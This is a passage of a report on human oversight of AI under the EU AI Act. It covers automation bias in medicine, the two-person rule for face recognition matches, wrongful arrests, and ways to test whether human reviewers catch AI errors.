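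After introducing AI, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at those done without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

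But the study has no comparison group of endoscopists who worked over the same months without AI, so another change at the centres could have caused the fall, such as a change in the mix of patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. That ratio would hold if, for example, doctors found adenomas in 35% of older patients and 13% of younger ones. At those rates, a drop in the share of older patients from 70% to 43% would lower the overall rate from 28.4% to 22.5% without any change in the doctors.

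Such a large shift in a few months would be surprising, and after adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the introduction of AI. But researchers can adjust only for what they have recorded, and busier schedules or a change in the reasons for referring patients might not appear in the data. A stronger study would randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups' unaided detection had changed.

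Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than a skill. The paper suggests that doctors who use AI continuously may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. An endoscopist used to seeing a marker on every polyp might look less carefully when there are no markers, but recover within a week. A lasting loss of skill would require retraining. A study that ends after three months can't distinguish between the two.

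A hospital that always uses the AI might still have a higher detection rate overall. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. But unaided skill still matters for oversight, because someone has to find the polyps that the AI misses. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect and that there was no established solution yet.

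### Remedies for automation bias

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested two remedies in one experiment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that influenced its output. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. In half of these cases, the radiologist saw the recommendation before deciding, and in the other half, only after making a first decision.

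The table sets these results beside those of the other experiments.

| Remedy | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Heatmaps cut the rate of following wrong advice from 36.1% to 17.8% (AuntMinnieEurope) | Six readers, who had already read the same mammograms twice |
| Warnings | Professionals who knew that a system might discriminate followed it as readily as others followed a fair one (Gaudeul and colleagues) | Nobody used the biased system without a warning |
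| Training | Doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned worse after wrong advice (Sánchez) | No untrained doctors for comparison |
| Deciding first | Wrong advice prevailed in 33.9% of cases, compared with 36.1% when the advice came first (AuntMinnieEurope) | Same six readers |
| Incentives | None of these experiments isolated the effect | Payment for results can reward following a biased system |

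Heatmaps had by far the largest effect, but that effect may not carry over to real errors. The researchers altered the AI's recommendation and presumably left the heatmap unchanged, so a reader might have become suspicious on seeing a worrying recommendation beside a heatmap that showed little. When an AI system makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap may be just as misleading as its recommendation. The simulated system that Dratsch and colleagues used could also display a heatmap, and their radiologists still did badly.

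The wider evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, AI with explanations was associated with larger gains over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could be responsible. The professionals in the hiring experiment could see how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade. Seeing that the generic system raised grades for being male didn't stop them from following its recommendations.

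An explanation probably helps most when checking it takes much less effort than doing the whole task. A radiologist can look at a highlighted area in seconds. A benefits clerk who reads "income declared inconsistently" still has to go through the bank statements, and may not do so with two hundred files to clear. Sánchez suggests a similar reason why AI has helped doctors detect polyps but not reason through complicated cases, and says nobody has tested it.

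The result on warnings is relevant to the AI Act, which requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The hiring professionals received a more specific warning, about the system they were using and the kind of mistake it would make. The experiment can't show what they would have done without it, so the warning may have had some effect. But it wasn't enough, and a general reminder on a screen seems unlikely to do better.

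It is too early to dismiss training. In the trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six cases and could consult an AI model. Half of the doctors got deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases. The trial shows that the training doesn't make doctors immune to wrong advice, but because there was no untrained group, it can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. Practice at catching the faults of a particular system may also help more than general lessons about AI.

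In the Milan experiment, having readers decide before seeing the AI's advice made a difference of only 4 cases out of 180. Readers who had already reached the right answer often gave it up. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who had read the images first said they changed a rating sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

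Pesapane and colleagues nevertheless suggest that radiologists should start with an unaided reading and record it. Even if this prevented few errors, the hospital would have a record of every case in which the AI changed a radiologist's mind, and could check whether the changes were improvements. Without a first reading, the hospital can learn very little from a radiologist's agreement with the AI.

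Dratsch suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment didn't test this. Accountability could easily backfire in an office where clerks have to justify only their disagreements with the system.

Another approach is to give the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this, too few to show a clear gain. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results compared with people alone, and also compared with the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. In the benefits office, the AI might check the arithmetic while the clerk judges whether an applicant's explanation is believable. That would be sensible, but someone would still have to oversee the arithmetic.

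### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green of the University of Michigan drew a more radical conclusion before most of these experiments were published. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that people are unable to provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm. They legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer every objection by pointing to the person who reviews the output. They also let agencies and vendors escape responsibility, because that person is the obvious one to blame when a decision is wrong.

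A benefits office might buy a system that refuses benefits to too many single parents. If a clerk approves every decision, the office can say so instead of having to defend the system's error rate. If a newspaper later reports on a family that lost its income, the office can discipline the clerk and keep the system.

Sánchez reports a case that supports part of this argument. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't have worked out these figures, but the hospitals could have done so from their records.

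Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual to the institution in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show with empirical evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. Before sending its first letter, the benefits office would need figures on how many wrong refusals its clerks catch with their real caseload.

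One objection to Green is that the failures of badly designed oversight don't show that well-designed oversight would fail. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with less work when they used AI, and people classifying birds with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight also suggest what to fix, such as a reviewer's workload or lack of information. On this view, Green is too pessimistic about people's ability to oversee AI and risks keeping out systems that would help them.

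But MASAI is a good example of the evidence Green wants. It shows that an institution can test an arrangement of people and AI before relying on it everywhere, and that the arrangement can pass. The reply is therefore much stronger against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms than against the proposal to make institutions prove that people can. Gaudeul and colleagues, who work within the Commission, also want to build oversight into the organisation instead of relying on individual overseers, although they don't call for a public vote.

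The difficulty of producing evidence is a more serious objection. A town council can't run a trial with 100,000 participants, and its evidence might be out of date after the next software update. Delaying a good system also does harm, as it would have done in Sweden. Requiring more evidence when the stakes are higher would deal with much of this. A small trial might be enough for a system that sorts letters, but a system that can stop a family's income should need considerably more. However, a trial could not settle whether the office should use an algorithm to decide on benefits at all, and Green wants the office to justify that choice separately.

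## The two-person rule for face recognition matches

Green would make an agency prove that its reviewers catch errors before it relies on them. For face recognition, the EU's legislators chose a simpler safeguard and required two reviewers. According to Blue Note Logic, a company that publishes the AI Act's obligations, Article 14(5) forbids a deployer from acting on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule is one of the few places where the law itself sets the number of overseers, and it will apply from 2 December 2027.

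### Which matches need two people

The rule covers remote biometric identification. *Recital 17*, part of the Act's introductory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The definition includes any type of biometric data, but the evidence in this section concerns faces.

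According to guidance from the European Commission, the definition covers software that compares a face from CCTV with a database of pictures from the internet. It does not cover a stadium gate that checks visitors against a list of banned fans, because the visitors actively step in front of the camera. It also excludes systems that only check whether a traveller matches their own passport.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Because the exemption depends on such a law, the rule may differ from country to country. The exemption could make sense for a border post with one officer on duty at night, but it is much harder to justify for a detective who has days to study a picture and whose mistake could put someone in jail. If a country used the exemption widely, a casino might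 still need two people to confirm a match before removing a guest, while the police could arrest the same person after only one officer had checked it.

### What the draft standard covers

The European draft's clause on biometric identification is about two pages long. Its five headings in DIN's contents list cover the technical prevention of unreviewed outputs, the review process and interface, reviewers' independence, documentation, and reviewers' competence.

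To prevent unreviewed outputs, a provider could hide the matched person's name until two people have confirmed the match from separate accounts. An inspector could check this in minutes. But the second person might click "confirm" only because the first one did, so the heading on independence matters most. The Act requires the two people to confirm the match "separately", but this could mean separately from each other or only separately from the system, so it doesn't settle whether they must decide independently.

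### How well people compare faces

People easily recognise faces they know but make many mistakes with strangers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photos with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained.

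Searching a large database makes the comparison harder, because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the person in the picture. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), participants saw a passport photo and eight similar faces that software had selected from more than a million. They had 18 seconds to decide which of the eight, if any, was the same person. Untrained people were right 47.6% of the time, passport staff who used the software in their daily work 48.1%, and specialist examiners 69.1%. Only seven examiners took part, and the experiment can't show whether they did better because of training or natural talent.

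Specialists do much better when they have time. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, compared results on an international test for forensic staff, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. Novices scored 76.2%, individual forensic examiners 91.0%, and laboratories that decided as a group 97.4%. The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on 20 comparisons, or about 26 minutes each. A security guard checking a visitor who is walking away from the camera has far less time.

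The same test included "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. They were about as accurate as the examiners and much faster, but almost a third of their errors were confident claims that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no errors of this kind, and they answered "inconclusive" far more often. I would prefer the examiners for a decision that could lead to an arrest.

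### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. This rate is realistic for untrained people. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), participants at first accepted 21% of pairs that showed different people.

Out of 1,000 false matches, the first reviewer confirms 200. If the second judges independently, she confirms 20% of those 200, so 40 of the original 1,000 (4%) get past both reviewers. If she copies the first reviewer half the time, she confirms 100 of the 200 by copying and another 20 by her own mistakes, so 120 (12%) get past both. Copying half the time therefore halves the number of false matches she catches, from 160 to 80.

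Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some strangers look alike to almost everyone. Suppose half of the false matches are easy to spot, and each reviewer confirms only 5% of them, while the other half are hard to spot, and each reviewer confirms 35%. The average is still 20%, but about 63 of the 1,000 now get past both reviewers.

The rule also has a loophole, because the Act requires confirmation by "at least two" people and an office could bring in a third whenever the first two disagree. With three independent reviewers, at least two would confirm 104 of the 1,000 false matches.

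| Arrangement | False matches confirmed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 |
| Two, independent | 40 |
| Two, independent, with half of the false matches hard | 63 |
| Two, independent, with a third to settle disagreements | 104 |
| Two, with the second copying half the time | 120 |

Carragher and Hancock measured the gain from combining answers by averaging the ratings of people who had worked alone. Individuals were right 81.8% of the time, pairs 84.9% and groups of three 88.5%. Averaging two answers from the same person gave 82.8%, so adding a second person helped more than asking the same person twice. On pairs of faces that showed different people, accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 80.0%, partly because participants became more inclined to answer "same" as they repeated the test. The AI Act's rule should stop more false matches than averaging does, because both reviewers have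 to confirm a match.

The two-person rule will also stop more of the true matches. The participants initially recognised 85% of the true matches, and two independent reviewers with that success rate would both confirm only 72%. This loss seems acceptable before an arrest, since the police can look for other evidence, but it is harder to accept in a search for a missing child.

### How a displayed answer changes the review

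Reviewers usually know the system's conclusion before they look at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers compare pairs of faces. Some saw no label, while others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, presented as a computer's or another person's decision. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers judged them to be the same person 25% of the time with the label "same person", 17% with "different people" and 19% with no label.

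Labels had the same effect whether they came from a person or a computer. Hiding the system's answer from the second reviewer therefore does little good if the screen shows that a colleague has already confirmed the match.

The volunteers could tell faces apart about as well with labels as without, but the labels changed how much resemblance they needed before answering "same". Telling reviewers to look more carefully therefore probably won't remove the bias. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, labels clearly shifted people's ratings for 4 of 12 pairs when the faces wore masks, but for only 1 of 12 when they didn't. Poor images, such as grainy CCTV pictures, could well increase the labels' influence in a similar way.

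Asking reviewers to decide before they see the system's answer protects people against false matches only if the reviewers can't change their decisions afterward. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recorded participants' own answers, then showed them a simulated system's answer and let them revise. When the system was wrong, the revised answers were less accurate than the original ones, even when participants had seen the faces for ten seconds.

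False matches are also easier to miss when they are rare. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when a tenth were. False matches could be rarer still in practice: Western Australia's police reported that 8 of 209 alerts (about 4%) were incorrect in a trial of live face recognition, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. If two independent reviewers each miss half of the false matches, they will both confirm a quarter of them.

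### What reviewers missed in wrongful arrests

US police have arrested at least 15 people since 2019 because of faulty face recognition results, according to a count by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). These cases show how people failed to stop false matches, although the AI Act doesn't apply to them and a list of known mistakes can't show how often reviewers are correct.

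Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch* reports that the officer in charge had apparently compared the match with her driving licence and social media photos. A second officer looking at the same pictures might easily have agreed with him. Lipps's bank records helped her because they showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

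In Reno, Nevada, a casino's face recognition system identified Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in another name, so the officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest and check the fingerprints afterwards. The officer suspected that Killinger had an accomplice in the department that issues driving licences. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* bases this account partly on Killinger's lawsuit. If this account is right, two people approved the arrest, but the sergeant was on the phone and did not compare the faces himself.

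Police in Jacksonville, Florida, held Jalil Richardson for 86 days after software rated him an 85% match for a man selling a stolen car. He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed that he had been at work. The only other investigative step that Reason magazine identified was showing a photo line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. The ACLU argues in a similar case that such a line-up isn't an independent test. If the software picks an innocent person, it does so because he resembles the culprit. The police then fill the line-up with people who resemble him, so he is likely to look more like the culprit than any of them do.

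Adding more reviewers, however careful, would not have prevented the arrest in a different Jacksonville case. Officers arrested a supermarket manager after someone sent his photos to an undercover officer posing as a child. WUSF's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) explains that the face match was correct, but an impersonator had taken the photos from the internet.

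In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a man to sue a detective over an arrest that allegedly relied on face recognition alone. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Prosecutors had dropped the charges after the man showed that he was not at the bank at the time. His alibi, like the bank records and the time cards, was evidence that did not depend on his face. Two reviewers can agree that two faces match without adding any such evidence.

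### What a standard would have to require

For a second reviewer to add protection, a standard would first have to ensure that the two reviewers decide independently. Neither reviewer should see the other's decision or the system's score, and the software should lock each answer once submitted. One rejection should stop the match, without a third opinion, and "inconclusive" should count as a rejection. The second reviewer shouldn't be the first one's boss or trainee, since people can copy a decision they expect even when they haven't seen it.

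Hiding the score isn't enough, because a reviewer who sees only the system's matches knows that the system has matched every pair. The provider could mix in pairs of similar-looking people whom it knows to be different. Reviewers could then no longer assume that the system had matched a pair, and pairs of different people would be less rare. The drawback is that reviewers would have more pairs to check, twice as many if half were planted.

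The planted pairs would also let an inspector check whether two reviewers work independently. Suppose each reviewer confirms 40 of the same 200 planted false matches. If they work independently, about 8 of the pairs they confirm should be the same, or perhaps 12 or 13 if some faces are much harder than others. If 24 are the same, then probably either the second reviewer is copying the first or both are following the same cue. The inspector would need a record of each reviewer's own answer, so a log that shows only "confirmed by two persons" would not be enough.

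A standard should require results on a face-matching test as evidence of competence, instead of years of service or a certificate. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which training courses lasting hours or days improved performance by around 6% or not at all. In the 2015 study by White and colleagues, the accuracy of individual passport officers ranged from 20% to 85%, so selecting accurate people could improve performance much more than a short course. The study recommends such selection and describes it as cheap.

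Finally, the instructions for use should state that two confirmations establish only that the faces appear to match. A 2024 settlement in Detroit requires independent evidence before the police seek a warrant, according to Eurasia Review. A standard written mainly for providers can't impose that duty on a police force, but it could require the software to prompt users for other evidence linking the person to the offence, and to record when they report none.

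## Testing whether oversight works

A provider who claims that people can effectively oversee its system needs evidence, and so does an inspector who doubts it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of possible methods, from an auditor working through a checklist to researchers giving overseers a system to monitor and counting how many of its errors they catch.

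### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues turn Article 14 into three sample checklist items: whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training in what the system can and cannot do, and whether there is a stop button. The benefits office from the earlier examples could answer "yes" to all three, even though its clerk has two hundred files a day and nobody has found out how many wrong refusals she catches.

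More items would help a little, such as questions about caseloads or how long an overseer may work without a break. But Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding items forever, and someone still has to decide what counts as "adequate" training. They warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its version of oversight was the best available.

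An experiment can test directly whether oversight works. The office could give its clerks recommendations, some of them known to be wrong, and record which ones they reverse. It could also test two screen designs and keep the better one. Such experiments are expensive because someone trained in psychology or human-computer interaction has to design them and interpret the results. The results may not hold in another office, and it is unclear whether the office should repeat the test after every software update or staff change. Small companies will have the most difficulty carrying out this kind of testing.

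People also disagree about what the right decision is for some of the harms that oversight should prevent. A tester can easily plant a miscalculated income in a file, because everyone accepts that it is wrong. Planting an unfair decision requires a definition of fairness, and the competing definitions cannot all be satisfied at once. Tests will therefore tend to concentrate on factual mistakes, and a clerk who catches those reliably may be bad at noticing discrimination.

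Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but unclear results are a poor trigger, since the benefits office's answers were clear. It would make more sense to base the decision on how much harm a missed error does. A system that can stop a family's income would then need an experiment even if its checklist results looked good.

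Spain's AI supervisory agency, in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025), recommends both a self-assessment questionnaire for companies and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether people notice. In one example, a system that grants aid to families proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the error, mark it as wrong and enter the correct range.

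### What a test for automation bias has to compare

The European draft standard has a short clause on testing for automation bias, but only its heading is public, in DIN's contents list. The heading does not show who takes the test, what errors they face, or what counts as passing.

A test for automation bias has to compare how clerks judge the same files with and without the system's recommendations. Counting missed errors is not enough, because if clerks reverse 55% of wrong recommendations, the other 45% may be hard cases. If clerks working alone get 80% of these files right, and clerks who see the wrong recommendation get 55% right, the recommendation has lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment lacked this comparison.

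A system could also pass a test for automation bias while its oversight remained poor. If clerks correctly judged 50% of the files the system got wrong when working alone, and 48% when working with the system, the bias would be only two percentage points, but more than half of the system's errors would still get through. A useful clause would therefore require the accuracy gap, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together.

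### How medical device makers test with users

Medical device makers have tested products with people for years. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards that arise from how people use a device and to test the final design with representative users. The consultancy Emergo by UL (2023) reports that regulators, including the European Medicines Agency and its British counterpart, widely accept the standard.

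The standard is based on the idea that devices have to suit people as they are. According to the guide site MedDeviceGuide, a clinician twelve hours into a shift, in a noisy ward with several alarms sounding, is a normal user under normal conditions. By the same reasoning, a clerk reviewing her 180th file of the day is a normal overseer.

IEC sells the standard, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a similar process in free, non-binding guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It looks at problems with earlier devices, interviews users, watches them work and runs small trials. The FDA advises ranking mistakes by how severe the harm could be, because it is very hard to estimate in advance how often people will make them.

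Next, the manufacturer reduces the hazards. The best option is a design that makes the mistake impossible, such as a connector that doesn't fit the wrong port. Safeguards such as alerts come second. Warnings and training come last, because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual with them. On this ranking, telling overseers about automation bias is among the weakest measures a provider can take, and much weaker than holding back rejection letters until a person has reviewed them.

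The manufacturer then tests the final design. The participants should resemble the intended users and perform every critical task under realistic conditions. They should receive the same training as customers, then wait between an hour and several days before the test, because they will forget some of what they learned. The manufacturer's own employees should not normally take part. Participants should not think aloud during the test, because people don't do that in actual use.

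Afterwards, the tester interviews the participants about each mistake. In an invented example from the FDA, three people start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The manufacturer learns from the interviews that the options on the screen confused them, so it redesigns the screen and tests it again.

If participants fail a critical task, a manufacturer that proposes more training as the fix must supply new data showing that the training works. This would be a good rule for AI oversight, because promising to train staff is an easy reply to any bad result.

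Mistakes in AI oversight can be harder to observe than mistakes in using medical devices. An observer can see a nurse press the wrong button, but can't tell from watching a clerk approve a refusal whether the refusal was correct. Testers of AI oversight therefore need cases with known answers. Such cases take time to prepare and may not exist in fields such as hiring.

### What fifteen participants can show

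The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. To support this figure, it cites a study in which 60 people used the same software. Samples of 15 drawn from these users found 97% of the known problems on average, and each found at least 90%. According to *What is an appropriate sample size?*, other regulators that recognise IEC 62366 don't specify a number.

Those problems were design flaws, such as a confusing menu. The FDA states that the test is meant to find such flaws and their causes, not to measure how often people make mistakes. Measuring that would require far more than fifteen people.

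Suppose each of the 15 participants has to catch one planted error, and all of them do. If the true failure rate were 18%, each person would have an 82% chance of success, and the chance that all 15 succeed would be 0.82¹⁵, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect result therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 18%. After *n* successes and no failures, the upper bound *p* on the failure rate is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

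| Participants, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If a single participant fails, the provider needs 93 people instead of 59 to keep the bound below 5%.

Giving each person many files only partly makes up for testing few people. If 15 clerks each get 20 planted errors, they make 300 decisions, but a careless clerk will miss many of hers, so these decisions contain less information than one decision each by 300 people. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how similar each person's results are to one another. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, and the 300 decisions are worth about 103 independent ones. A measured hit rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage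 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a good arrangement from a terrible one, but not to enforce a minimum hit rate of 75%.

### Why a good result may not carry over

Suppose clerks achieve a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% in a test in which half of 1,000 outputs are wrong. They reject 400 wrong outputs and 25 correct ones, so 94% of their rejections are justified. In daily use, perhaps only 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. At the same rates, the clerks reject 16 wrong outputs and 49 correct ones, so only about a quarter of their rejections are justified. A manager who looked at those rejections might well conclude that the clerks were rejecting outputs without good reason.

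If every rejection became final, the office would send out 53 errors, compared with 20 from the system alone. Treating rejections as final would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than about three times as much harm as a wrongly rejected output. If a colleague rechecks each rejected output, the 49 false alarms take some time but do little other harm.

The rates are also likely to change when errors become rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked for targets that appeared in as few as 2% of images. They found a smaller share of the targets than when half of the images contained one, but also raised fewer false alarms, because they were more reluctant to report anything. If the clerks' hit rate fell to 60% and their false-alarm rate to 1%, they would catch 12 of the 20 errors and reject about 10 correct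 outputs, so the test would have overstated both rates. Planting fewer errors would make the test more realistic, but the provider would then need many more files.

People who know they are in a test also expect errors and look for them. Occasionally, a test makes them less alert instead. In another of the FDA's invented examples, a participant doesn't check an expiry date because it doesn't occur to him that parts supplied for a test could be out of date. The FDA accepts such "test artifacts" as an explanation for some mistakes, but warns that a large number of them suggests an unrealistic test. Providers will have a strong incentive to blame failures on the test but none to question successes.

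Short test sessions miss the effects of fatigue. In one study, airport screeners' performance declined after ten minutes when the workload was high, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. A test of the benefits clerk should therefore include the last hour of her working day.

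Finally, an update to the AI system may make an old test result unreliable. Suppose an update cuts the system's errors from 20 in 1,000 to 5. The remaining five could be the most convincing ones, and the clerks' old hit rate came largely from errors that no longer occur. The FDA lets manufacturers limit a retest to the tasks that a change affects. This works well when those tasks are easy to identify, as with a new battery door, but a retrained model may go wrong in places nobody expected. A provider should at least check what kinds of errors the model now makes before relying on an old result.

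### Planted errors in airport screening

Airports avoid some of these problems by testing people during their normal work. In a method called threat image projection, scanners occasionally insert a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and record whether the screener notices. Schwaninger and Wales note that the idea of artificial signals is older than airport screening, and that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it in 1964 in connection with radar monitors. The US Transportation Security Administration wrote in *Threat Image Projection* that it used the results to evaluate individual officers and shape their training.

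In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how well these scores measure performance. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to insert an artificial threat into 2.9% of bag images. When a screener reported a threat, the system immediately showed whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener checked the bag again without it.

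Buser and colleagues also had the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on the planted images were more likely to catch these items. This is the most useful finding for AI oversight, because it suggests that a cheap, frequent test can predict performance on a realistic one. But it comes from a single airport, and an earlier study they cite found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

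A screener's score also needs to be based on enough planted images to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images weren't too easy. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score has consequences for the screener.

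Their data fitted the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Raising the test's reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires making it about 3.9 times as long, which means using roughly 390 images instead of 100. If the benefits office planted errors in 3% of the 200 files its clerk handles each day, she would see six a day. It would have 100 results after 17 working days and 390 after 65, or about three months. The office could estimate the average hit rate of ten clerks much sooner, because together they would see 60 planted errors a day.

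Planting errors may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in only 10% of the 250 real trials. Students found it more often, with hardly any more false alarms, when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either spread among the real ones or grouped in the middle.

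In a second experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os, and the improvement depended on how often each letter appeared in the extra trials. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets help only if they closely resemble the real ones. Finding letters on a screen is very different from checking benefit claims, but the result suggests that an office that planted only income errors might train its clerk to check incomes and leave her no better at spotting a misread disability certificate.

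Realistic test items are hard to make, even when they are X-ray images. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Similarly, a clerk who learns to recognise planted files can earn an excellent score while missing real errors.

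The system in Buser and colleagues' study also recorded only hits and misses, so the scores have no false-alarm rate. Airports can measure false alarms by showing stored images of harmless bags. To do the same, a benefits office would have to include files whose recommendations it knows are correct.

AESIA advises against planting errors in live systems because they could lead to real mistakes, and would allow its forced-error mode only in test environments. If the office altered a real family's recommendation and the clerk missed the change, the family could lose its income. But a clerk in a test environment knows that she is being tested. The office could instead add invented applicants to her ordinary queue and have the software withdraw their files before any letter goes out. Six extra files a day at 2.4 minutes each would take about a quarter of an hour, which the office should deduct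 from her caseload.

### Checking real decisions

Planted errors cover only the mistakes somebody has thought of, so the office also needs a second person to recheck a random sample of real decisions. This is a slow way to measure a hit rate. In the example with 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, a clerk who catches 16 errors accepts 935 outputs, of which 4 are wrong. A random sample of 200 accepted outputs would contain fewer than one missed error on average, and none about 38% of the time. But any missed error it does contain may be of a kind that nobody knew about, and the office can then plant similar errors to find out how often its clerks miss them.

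The office's logs provide some further evidence that is easy to collect. If the clerk usually approves files within ten seconds, she can't be reading the evidence. A falling rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, because the system may have improved or the clerk may have stopped checking. Successful appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but not the ones that claimants never appeal. They rarely reveal wrong approvals, because people seldom complain about a benefit they shouldn't have received.

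### What providers and deployers can each test

A provider can test its design before sale, but it can't test an office it has never seen.

| | Provider, before sale | Deployer, before and during use |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recruits who resemble customers' staff | Its own clerks, including new ones |
| Errors | Faults known from development, planted in test files | Planted errors based on local cases, and real errors found by rechecking |
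| Conditions | A simulated caseload | The actual caseload, deadlines and managers |
| Changes | The effect of each update on the system's errors | Staff turnover, new kinds of applicant and the effect of updates on its clerks |

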